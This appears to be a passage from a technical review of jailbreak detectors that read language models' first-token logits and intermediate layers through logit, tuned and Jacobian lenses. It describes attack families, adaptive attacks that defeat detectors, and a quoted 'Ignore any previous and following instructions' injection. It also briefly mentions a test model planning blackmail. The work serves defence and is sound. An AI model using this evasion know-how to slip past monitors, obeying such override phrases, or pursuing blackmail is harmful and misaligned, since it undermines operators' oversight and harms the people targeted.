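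Hu and colleagues also plotted detection quality against each model's resistance to human-written jailbreaks, and found that MULI worked better on the more resistant models. They take this as support for their starting idea, since a model with stronger safety training should have a stronger tendency to refuse. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling* reports that stronger alignment makes jailbreaks harder to detect, but its detectors classify the model's replies, and a well-trained model produces few harmful ones. MULI relies only on a tendency to refuse, which can be present on every toxic prompt.

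A model's resistance to jailbreaks only partly explains how well its first-token probabilities detect toxic prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded against Vicuna 7B 65% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' tests, yet a detector built on it caught 32.9% of toxic prompts, compared with 28.7% for one built on Llama 3 8B. Even a detector built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no refusal training, caught 9.4%, more than Llama Guard did. First-token probabilities depend on a prompt's topic as well as on how likely the model is to refuse it, and a classifier with a weight for every token can use both.

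Hu and colleagues expect MULI to work poorly on models with weak safety training. They did not test it against attackers who adapt to the detector, or on models whose users have trained the refusals away. In those cases they suggest running it on a separate, well-trained model, but the operator then has to run a second model again. *SelfGrader* (2026) reduces the dependence on refusal words by using the logits of number tokens, which form an ordered scale.

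### Comparing the first token with hidden states

*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared logits with hidden states for detecting jailbreaks in models that take images as well as text. The jailbreaks came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs 1,680 unsafe questions with images, such as a picture of an illegal activity with the activity's name written underneath. Ordinary image questions looked different enough from these attacks to make detection too easy, so the researchers created 1,800 safe questions in the same format, on topics such as health and finance.

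The classifier was a logistic regression on the first-token logits, trained on 130 unsafe and 90 safe questions and 1,000 ordinary ones from another dataset. LLaVA 7B, one of the models, complied with 70.8% of the attacks. The classifier missed 7.0% of them and had an AUROC of 0.970. As in MULI, log-probabilities worked nearly as well as logits, while plain probabilities were much worse.

The logits were most useful at the first reply token and became less useful from the second token onward as the reply went on. Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more confident in its own text and gradually loses information about the question. The logits of the token that ends the reply were informative again, but by then the user has the answer. These results are averages over one benchmark, and individual attacks can differ. For example, in Chua and colleagues' experiments, CodeAttack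 prompts looked harmless until the model began to reply.

To compare the logits with hidden states, Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer. From about layer 10, the hidden states worked roughly as well as the first-token logits, and in the middle layers as well or better. The last few layers were slightly worse. However, these hidden states were taken one position later, after the model had chosen its first token. When the researchers repeated the test at the final prompt position, the middle layers beat the logits. The last layers roughly matched them, as expected, because the model computes the logits from the last hidden state. An operator who already has access to the model's internals can therefore gain a little on this benchmark by reading the middle layers.

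A simpler test casts doubt on the benchmark itself. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and was never trained to refuse requests.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's first-token logits | 0.970 | 7.0% |
| CLIP, text only | 0.958 | 6.4% |
| CLIP, image only | 0.857 | 15.8% |
| CLIP, text and image | 0.953 | 8.3% |

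CLIP's representation of the question text did almost as well as the logits and missed slightly fewer attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues read through the data and found phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly" in the attacks but not in the safe questions. The attack images were also darker and gloomier. A classifier can score close to 0.970 by learning such differences, so the score is not evidence that LLaVA itself detects the attacks. The hidden-state classifiers have the same problem because they used the same data.

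Zhao, Xu and colleagues also tried using the classifier to prevent harmful replies. Whenever it flagged an attack, they replaced the first token with "Sorry, answering your question will generate harmful content, because" and let the model continue. InstructBLIP, another of the models, continued one of these replies by calling the activity illegal but then gave general tips for doing it, so an operator would do better to stop the reply.

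### Using the model's confidence

MULI and the classifier on LLaVA's logits both learn which tokens matter. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that uses only the probability of the most likely first token, whichever token that is. They call this probability the model's confidence. They hypothesise that a jailbreak pulls the model towards both compliance and refusal, which makes its confidence lower than after an ordinary question.

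Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, makes two changes before it reads the confidence. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." in front of every prompt. It also divides all the logits by a number $\tau$, called the temperature:

$$c_\tau(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The detector flags the prompt if $c_\tau(x)$ is below a threshold. The temperature is useful when a model is almost certain of its first token on every prompt, because it can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, three tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 1 on one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 on another. At $\tau = 1$ the confidences are 73% and 79%. At $\tau = 2$ they are 62% and 58%, reversing the order. The second prompt's confidence falls more because it has two fairly strong alternatives, while the first has only one. Chen and colleagues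 observed that jailbreaks usually have more evenly spread alternatives, like the second prompt.

The added instruction mattered much more than the temperature. The table shows the AUROC against AutoDAN, the attack that evolves readable prompts, with temperature scaling in both columns.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
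| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that the detector ranks 95% of the pairs in the wrong order. Vicuna's confidence was higher after AutoDAN prompts than after harmless ones, probably because AutoDAN optimises its prompts to make a particular opening likely. Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, because Vicuna 7B's confidence was usually lower, as expected, after prompts from Cipher, an attack that encodes the request (AUROC 0.80). A single threshold can't detect both attacks unless something else changes the scores, as the instruction does. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction affects the first token more strongly after harmless prompts, and they suggest that jailbreak text draws the model's attention away from the instruction.

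The paper mainly reports AUROC, but the false positive rates are high. On Llama 2 7B, Free Jailbreak Detection caught 93% of AutoDAN prompts while flagging 13% of harmless ones. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 68% and flagged 23%. A much older method, which measures how improbable the prompt's text is, worked better on Vicuna and Guanaco against the unreadable suffixes that GCG produces. On Vicuna 7B, the older method had an AUROC of 0.99 against GCG, compared with 0.73 for Free Jailbreak Detection.

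The detector can fairly be called "free" in computing time, since a set of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without it and 396 seconds with it. But the instruction becomes part of every prompt, so it also changes the replies to harmless ones. With the instruction, the model did better on one test of reply quality and slightly worse on another.

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of both the model and the detector. They changed GCG to search for suffixes that also evaded detection, and the AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. When they built the attacks on a different model and transferred them to Vicuna, the AUROC stayed near 0.9. The researchers recommend keeping the detector secret, and suggest that future detectors use the model's internal features as well as its confidence.

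### Reading the first five tokens

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, also use the shape of the distribution instead of particular words, but they let a classifier learn which shapes are suspicious. At each of the first five reply positions, they take the 50 largest probabilities and store their negative logarithms:

$$H_{ij} = -\ln p_{i,(j)} \qquad i = 1,\dots,5 \qquad j = 1,\dots,50$$

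Here $p_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability at position $i$. A support vector machine then classifies the resulting 250 numbers, using a boundary between the two groups that can be curved rather than only flat. The model has to produce the first four tokens of its reply before the fifth position can be read, but the operator can hold those tokens back until the check is done.

An automatic judge had rated every attack prompt in the experiments as successful against the model being tested. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and factual questions. On Llama 2, the detector caught 99.8% of GCG prompts and 100% of AutoDAN prompts, with false positive rates of 0.25% or less. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 94% of attacks overall but flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts. The tests left out the hard cases, such as harmless role-play and plain harmful questions. The results show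 that successful jailbreaks differ from ordinary prompts, but not which differences the classifier uses.

The detector responds to more than a compliant opening. When Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is", the false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The extra instruction made the model's output distribution look less like the one an attack produces.

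The classifier did badly on kinds of attack missing from its training data. The table shows the share of attacks it caught on Vicuna. PAIR and PAP both use a language model to reword the request, and PAP adds persuasion.

| Training attacks | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 5% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 3% |
| PAIR | 34% | 13% | 83% | 84% |
| GCG and PAIR | 99% | 2% | 71% | 68% |

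Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data must include examples from each family of attacks, but not every attack in the family. They don't consider this a major disadvantage because retraining takes only seconds. But an operator can retrain only after discovering the new attack, and until then a detector trained on GCG may catch no AutoDAN prompts. The detector can also misclassify new kinds of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of prompts from a programming dataset, and 8.6% after 200 of them were added to the training data. On Llama 2, it flagged 0.2% before any were added.

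Limited access to the probabilities also constrains detection. OpenAI's service returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so for its models the researchers used those five at 25 positions. In a test with only 40 attack prompts, they caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4, with 9.5% false positives. On Vicuna, the same restriction lowered the detection rate from 94% to 79%. MULI cannot run in full on such a service because it has a weight for every token.

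Candogan and colleagues' evidence on adaptive attackers conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result. Candogan and colleagues modified GCG to find suffixes that both jailbreak Llama 2 and keep its output distribution close to the average for harmless prompts. The modified attack never succeeded within 500 steps, while ordinary GCG usually needed between 20 and 300. They think this suggests that it is hard to get a harmful reply while keeping the distribution normal. However, their attacker had a harder task than a real one. To get past the detector, a prompt only has to be classified as harmless, and harmless prompts themselves vary a good deal around the average. Chen and colleagues let their attacker work against the detector directly, which is a more realistic test of an attacker who knows about the detector.

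The newest models in these experiments, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a version of the approach as one baseline for predicting when a model will fail to refuse, but with one feature for each vocabulary token.

Candogan and colleagues also ran their classifier on hidden states instead of first-token probabilities, with the same training and test prompts. This made almost no difference on Llama 2, where the original detector was already close to perfect. On Vicuna, where the original detector had the most trouble with false alarms, the false positive rate dropped from 12.5% to 0.25% on instructions and from 11.7% to zero on factual questions. Detection of AutoDAN rose from 96% to 100%, and of PAIR from 79% to 91%. Only detection of PAP fell, from 84% to 64%, a difference of five prompts out of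 25. Candogan and colleagues attribute the improvement to information lost when the detector keeps only a small part of the logits.

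## How the logit lens decodes a middle layer

First-token probing uses the output of the model's final step, which turns the last hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies the same step to hidden states from earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 with experiments on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) recounts that in those experiments the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. For example, after the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token in an earlier layer was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive".

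### The same final step, applied early

For the final prompt position $N$ and layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

$$u^{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_N^{\ell})\,W_U$$

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with ordinary logits. At the last layer, this is the formula the model itself uses to choose its first reply token, so the lens gives exactly the first-token logits there.

The method can work at earlier layers because the hidden state is a running sum, so the last one equals the middle one plus everything that the later layers add:

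$$h_N^{L} = h_N^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a_N^{k} + m_N^{k}\right)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum on the right. If the later layers mostly refine a prediction already present in the middle layer, the result will be close to the model's final prediction.

Suppose a model has two numbers in each hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary. Its unembedding matrix scores "Sure" as twice the first number, "Sorry" as twice the second, and "I" as half the sum of the two numbers. After a middle layer, the hidden state is (1, 7). A common form of normalisation divides both numbers by their root mean square, which is 5 here. The later layers add (6, −6) to the unnormalised state.

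| | Hidden state | Normalised | Logits: Sure, Sorry, I | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.4, 2.8, 0.8 | 7%, 82%, 11% |
| Last layer | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 82%, 7%, 11% |

First-token probing would give "Sorry" a probability of only 7%, while the logit lens gives it 82% at the middle layer. This suggests that the model was going to refuse before later layers changed its output. A detector could use the lens to look for this kind of reversal.

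### Why the readout can be wrong

A middle layer may not use the same format as the last one. Suppose the middle layer in the example stores its two numbers in the opposite order, as (7, 1), and a later layer swaps them back. The lens would then give "Sure" a probability of 82%, although the hidden state contains the same information as before. A probe trained on that layer would avoid this problem because it learns its own weights for the two numbers.

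Real models do change the format of their hidden states between layers. The documentation for the software package *Tuned Lens* says that representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". Belrose and colleagues measured this drift in Pythia 12B, an open model, by comparing how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at different layers. These patterns were less similar the further apart two layers were, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A few numbers also varied far more than the rest, but only in some layers, which can distort the normalisation.

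The logit lens's results vary by model. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that kept the model's last layer. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position.

The logit lens can be biased even when its output is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large amount of text, once for the logit lens and once for the model's real output. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A high probability for "Sorry" in a middle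 layer may therefore mean little by itself, because the lens might give that token a high probability on every prompt. Comparing different prompts at the same layer is safer.

The logit lens works worst on early layers. Zhou and colleagues decoded only meaningless tokens from layers where their classifiers could already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so meaningless tokens are not evidence that a layer lacks this information.

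The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show, because the lens only scores individual tokens. If a model splits "phishing" into "ph" and "ishing", the word has no single score. A more complex idea, such as that the user's cover story is implausible, may have no matching token.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the change of format by training a small translator for each layer. Their tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before the usual final step:

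$$u_{\text{tuned}}^{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(A_\ell h_N^{\ell} + b_\ell\big)\,W_U$$

The matrix can undo a rotation or a swap. In the example with the reversed numbers, a matrix that swaps the two would turn (7, 1) back into (1, 7), and the readout would again be "Sorry". The vector adds the average change from the later layers, which the logit lens treats as zero.

Training needs no labels, because the target is the model's own final distribution. If $p_k$ is the final probability of token $k$ and $q_k^{\ell}$ is the tuned lens's probability for it, training minimises the KL divergence between the two, averaged over many token positions:

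$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k^{\ell}}\right]$$

The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training does not change the model. Each translator starts as the plain logit lens, with $A_\ell$ leaving the hidden state as it is and $b_\ell$ at zero. It then trains for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens of text. Belrose and colleagues argue that this target does not reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned, a known risk with probes trained on human labels.

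On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens relies on much the same features as the model.

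A tuned lens can also keep working after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On assistant conversations with Vicuna, the LLaMA lens worked about as well as the Vicuna lens. An operator who updates a chat model may therefore not have to retrain its lenses.

### Skipping ahead to the answer

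The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the model's final output. This training doesn't require the lens to show what the model computes in its intermediate layers, so the lens may show the final prediction instead.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. If the later layers add (6, −6) on every text in the training data, the tuned lens will learn that vector as $b_\ell$. It will then turn the middle layer's (1, 7) into (7, 1) and give "Sure" a probability of 82%. This predicts the output perfectly but loses the "Sorry" that made the middle layer interesting.

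In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to work out "Mars" before answering "red". From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens gave "red". The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments below about 58%, then "Mars" and later "red" in the upper layers. On other prompts, the tuned lens ranked some intermediate words, but below words that belonged to the output.

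Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of $b_\ell$. That vector is the same for every prompt, so it can improve the average prediction but adds no information about any particular prompt. It is therefore unlikely to help a detector in those layers.

Belrose and colleagues rate the tuned lens above the logit lens, while Gurnee and colleagues prefer the logit lens. They disagree mostly about what a lens is for. The tuned lens is clearly better for predicting the output from a middle layer. But the information useful for detecting jailbreaks may be what the output no longer shows, and for that purpose the plain logit lens has an advantage in the layers where it works.

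### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that corrects for the change of format without training it to predict the output. It measures what happens to the last hidden state when a number in a middle hidden state changes very slightly. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, with one entry for every pair of a middle number and a final number. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that makes about 16.8 million entries. The Jacobian lens uses an average of many such tables:

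$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right] \qquad\qquad u_{\text{Jac}}^{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(J_\ell h_N^{\ell}\big)\,W_U$$

Here $t$ is the position where the change happens, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each to try to keep only the general meaning of a direction. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix that meaning with how the model uses the direction in that context. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the hidden state unchanged.

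In the example, adding a fixed (6, −6) does not alter the effect of a small change, so the Jacobian lens still gives "Sorry". If a later layer swaps the two numbers, the Jacobian includes the swap, so the lens corrects for it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, explains more generally that a lens trained to match the output picks up everything that usually accompanies a thought, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. The Jacobian lens instead measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off that further processing.

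The lens also includes effects on later tokens. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is likely to appear in its output. The reviewer points out that versions restricted to a single token position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. This could matter for jailbreaks when a model is likely to mention illegality in its third sentence but not in its first word.

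Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They checked how high each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last overall, and it found almost none of these words on two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. These tests only cover cases where the intermediate word differs from the output. That puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage by design, but it is also the case that matters for a jailbreak that changes a refusal into an answer.

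A causal test gave a similar result. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the direction that either of the other lenses gave for that word.

The method needs fairly little data and compute. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens computed from ten texts beat the other two lenses, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, computing a lens from four texts took about an hour on eight GPUs. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) have since adapted the lens as one of five detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material such as a web page.

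### What the Jacobian lens still misses

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens gives noisy results in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because those layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the lens fails to read what is there.

It also has only one output per token. In a test where the model planned to blackmail someone, the lens showed only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including words that take several tokens. For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would come, and averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages:

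$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. This lens found "blackmail" as a whole word, and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the lens sometimes skips ahead, as the tuned lens does.

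A more basic problem is that a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. It predicted a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. When they instead asked Claude when the events took place, "past" appeared while it processed the same passage. A model could likewise respond to signs of a jailbreak without any word like "harmful" appearing in the lens.

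Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states with combinations of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. These combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. A probe on the full hidden state can also use the remaining variation, though much of it may be irrelevant to harm.

### Trained lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model

Trained lenses become expensive as models grow, because the size of each matrix rises with the square of the length of the hidden state. In Llama 3.3 70B, a hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so a single translator has about 67 million values to learn. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this cost with a system called OmniLens. It replaces the full matrix with a small correction to the plain logit lens:

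$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_\ell C_\ell$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $C_\ell$ reduces the 8,192 numbers to $r = 64$, and $B_\ell$ expands them back to 8,192. Each translator therefore has only about 1.06 million learned values, 1.6% of the full number. Pettyjohn and colleagues used this reduction to place six lenses in every layer, on the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps as well as on the running sum.

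| Lenses for Llama 3.3 70B | Values to learn | Memory for training them |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrices, one lens per layer | 5.4 billion | about 64 GB |
| Full matrices, 482 lenses | 32.4 billion | 388 GB |
| OmniLens, 482 lenses | 0.5 billion | 6.1 GB |

Each GPU had to hold all the lenses in its 40 GB of memory, so only the OmniLens version fit. Training took about 360 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or about 1,440 GPU-hours.

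A second saving concerns the comparison with the model's output. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the full KL divergence needs a term for each one. OmniLens computes the terms for the most probable tokens, a set $H$, and estimates the rest from $n$ random samples:

$$\hat D = \sum_{k \in H} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{t_i}}{r_{t_i}}\ln\frac{p_{t_i}}{q_{t_i}}$$

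Here $r_{t_i}$ is the probability of drawing the sampled token $t_i$. Dividing by it makes the estimate equal the full KL divergence on average. A version that ignores all tokens outside $H$ needs less computation, but on GPT-2 it gave clearly worse lenses in the early layers. It could also be a poor choice for jailbreak detection, since MULI's results suggest that a refusal word can carry information even when it is very improbable in the final output. On the 70B model, the full comparison would also have fitted in memory, so it was the smaller matrices that made that run possible.

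The small matrices lose some accuracy. On GPT-2, the top token matched that of a full tuned lens 89% of the time in the last layer, but only 57% in the first. For the 70B model, Pettyjohn and colleagues had no full tuned lens to compare with. OmniLens makes the tuned lens practical for large models, but it still trains its lenses to match the final output, so the objection that such a lens can skip ahead to that output still applies.

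## Jailbreak detectors built on the logit lens

For a single token position in Llama 3 8B, the logit lens produces 128,256 scores at each of 32 layers, or about 4.1 million. A detector has to reduce these to one score. Some detectors keep only the scores of a few informative words, such as "sorry". Others track the probabilities of a few possible answers from layer to layer, and others measure only how uncertain each prediction is.

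### Refusal words in the middle layers

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that take images as well as text. They first collected a model's replies to harmful questions about images and listed the most frequent refusal words. They then applied the logit lens at the final prompt position, looked at the top five tokens in every layer, and added any missing refusal-related tokens to the list. They repeated this until hardly any new ones appeared.

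HiddenDetect's final list has 20 tokens. Some are words of apology, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but more than half describe the request or warn about it, such as "illegal", "deadly" and "warning". "Cannot" isn't on the list. The method therefore measures signs of harm at least as much as signs of a coming refusal.

Jiang and colleagues turn the list $R$ into a vector $r$ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the 20 listed tokens and 0 for all others. At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between $r$ and the lens's logits:

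$$F_\ell = \frac{u^\ell \cdot r}{\lVert u^\ell\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{\sum_{k \in R} u_k^\ell}{\sqrt{20}\,\lVert u^\ell\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so $F_\ell$ is the sum of the 20 listed logits divided by a measure of how large all the logits are. The paper's formula leaves out the final normalisation, but multiplying every logit by the same number would not change $F_\ell$ anyway. However, adding the same number to every logit would change $F_\ell$ without changing the model's probabilities, so $F_\ell$ can differ between two prompts for reasons unrelated to the listed words.

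The next step is to choose the layers. Jiang and colleagues ran six harmful and six harmless prompts through the model and subtracted the average similarity of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones:

$$D_\ell = \bar F_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar F_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

They found the first and last layers with a larger difference than the model's final layer, and kept everything in between. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, which has 32 layers, this gave layers 16 to 29, counting from 0. The score of a new prompt is the area under its similarity curve over these layers:

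$$s = \sum_{\ell=16}^{28}\frac{F_\ell + F_{\ell+1}}{2}$$

In the paper's illustration, the similarities are −0.001, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 for a harmful query, and −0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006 for a harmless one. If each set came from five neighbouring layers, the scores would be about 0.052 and 0.020, and a threshold between them would flag only the harmful query.

Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it does not train any weights, but it depends on labelled prompts for both the word list and the choice of layers. One of the six harmful examples asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list in an image, as does FigStep, one of the attacks in the test data.

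### How well the word list works

The table shows HiddenDetect's AUROC on three models. FigTxt and FigImg are text and image versions of FigStep.

| Test set | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| Average | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |

The best competing method, GradSafe, averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721. It uses gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely.

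The highest scores are probably inflated. For MM-SafetyBench and FigImg, the harmless examples were ordinary image questions from another benchmark. Zhao, Xu and colleagues had found that such questions look so different from the attacks that detection becomes too easy. XSTest is a fairer test because its harmless questions sound dangerous, but most of its unsafe prompts are harmful questions without a jailbreak.

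Detection performance depends heavily on which layers are used. In a separate comparison on FigImg, AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 with only the remaining layers. HiddenDetect weights every layer in its range equally, so uninformative layers can obscure the signal from useful ones. A trained classifier could learn to ignore the uninformative layers.

Detection worked best at layers before the last ones. On LLaVA, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, while at the final layer many harmful prompts had lower refusal scores than harmless ones. This is some evidence for the main argument for the logit lens, which is that a middle layer can show a refusal signal that has faded by the output.

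However, HiddenDetect's signal was weaker on jailbreaks, the prompts that an operator most needs to catch. When Jiang and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with direct versions of the same requests, the refusal words scored lower on the jailbreaks and peaked in later layers. Attacks with a later peak tended to succeed more often.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested HiddenDetect on five other attacks. MML encodes the request and has the model decode it, VAJM and UMK alter the pixels of an image, and JOOD and HADES manipulate the prompt in other ways. These are HiddenDetect's AUROCs:

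| Attack | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.453 | 0.913 | 0.337 |
| JOOD | 0.958 | 0.886 | 0.851 |
| HADES | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| VAJM | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.744 |
| UMK | 0.931 | 0.968 | 0.533 |

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect did well on four attacks but worse than guessing on MML. On Qwen2.5-VL, it averaged only 0.676. MML scores may be low because an encoded request brings up few of the listed words, but that would not explain the good result on CogVLM.

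Liang and colleagues compared it with their own detector, which uses the hidden states directly. They trained a probe at every layer on plain harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks. They then trained a second small network to learn the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for harmless prompts. The detector flags prompts that deviate from this pattern. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every attack tested on every model.

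With scores this close to perfect, it is hard to rule out that a probe is picking up some superficial difference between the attacks and the harmless prompts. GradSafe also scored between 0.995 and 1.000 on MML, so those prompts were apparently easy to separate by other means. The comparison shows that the models held usable information that the 20 words didn't capture, but not that this information was about harm.

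### When the words change

A word list can also look for signs that the model will comply. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, chose ten affirmative words and word stems, including "sure", "certain" and "glad". They added up the probabilities that the logit lens gave these words at each layer and averaged the sum over $N$ harmful prompts:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t \in A} P_\ell(t \mid x_j)$$

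$A$ is the set of affirmative words and $x_j$ is a prompt. The sum was high only towards the end of each model. It jumped at layer 28 of 32 in Mistral 7B and at layers 21 to 24 in Llama 2 7B. A detector that relies on words like "sure" would therefore find little signal in the first half of either model.

A detector might not find much of use in the later layers either. The prompts were plain harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and Llama 2 complied with none of the AdvBench requests in the same paper's tests. The affirmative words still rose in its later layers, so their appearance there doesn't mean the model is about to comply. The score also averages over harmful prompts only, so it doesn't show whether harmless prompts would produce the same rise.

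Ouyang and colleagues' method, Layer-AdvPatcher, uses the score to find layers to retrain so that harmful replies become less likely, not to detect jailbreaks. Retraining made the affirmative words much weaker in those late layers, but this evidently did not guarantee that an attack would fail. On Mistral, the success rate of the suffix attack GCG rose from 41% to 59%, and that of PAIR, which rewords the request, rose from 63% to 75%, although an automatic judge still rated the replies as less harmful on average.

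Ouyang and colleagues name the choice of words as a limitation, since models respond differently to the same tokens. Further training can also change which words a model's hidden states decode to. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) applied the logit lens to a Llama model before and after fine-tuning it to consider the intent behind a request. Before fine-tuning, harmful prompts decoded to "cannot" in the early layers and "I" in later ones. After fine-tuning, this pattern was gone, but the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separate.

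If an operator updates a model in this way, a word-based detector could stop working without the operator noticing. A probe might also need retraining, but the hidden states would still contain the information it uses.

### Following the answer from layer to layer

Belrose and colleagues tested their tuned lens without using refusal words, on a task where the possible answers are known in advance. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without a prompt injection. The injection was an instruction to "Ignore any previous and following instructions" and print a particular wrong answer. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking, but the attacker wants to replace the model's task rather than get help with something harmful.

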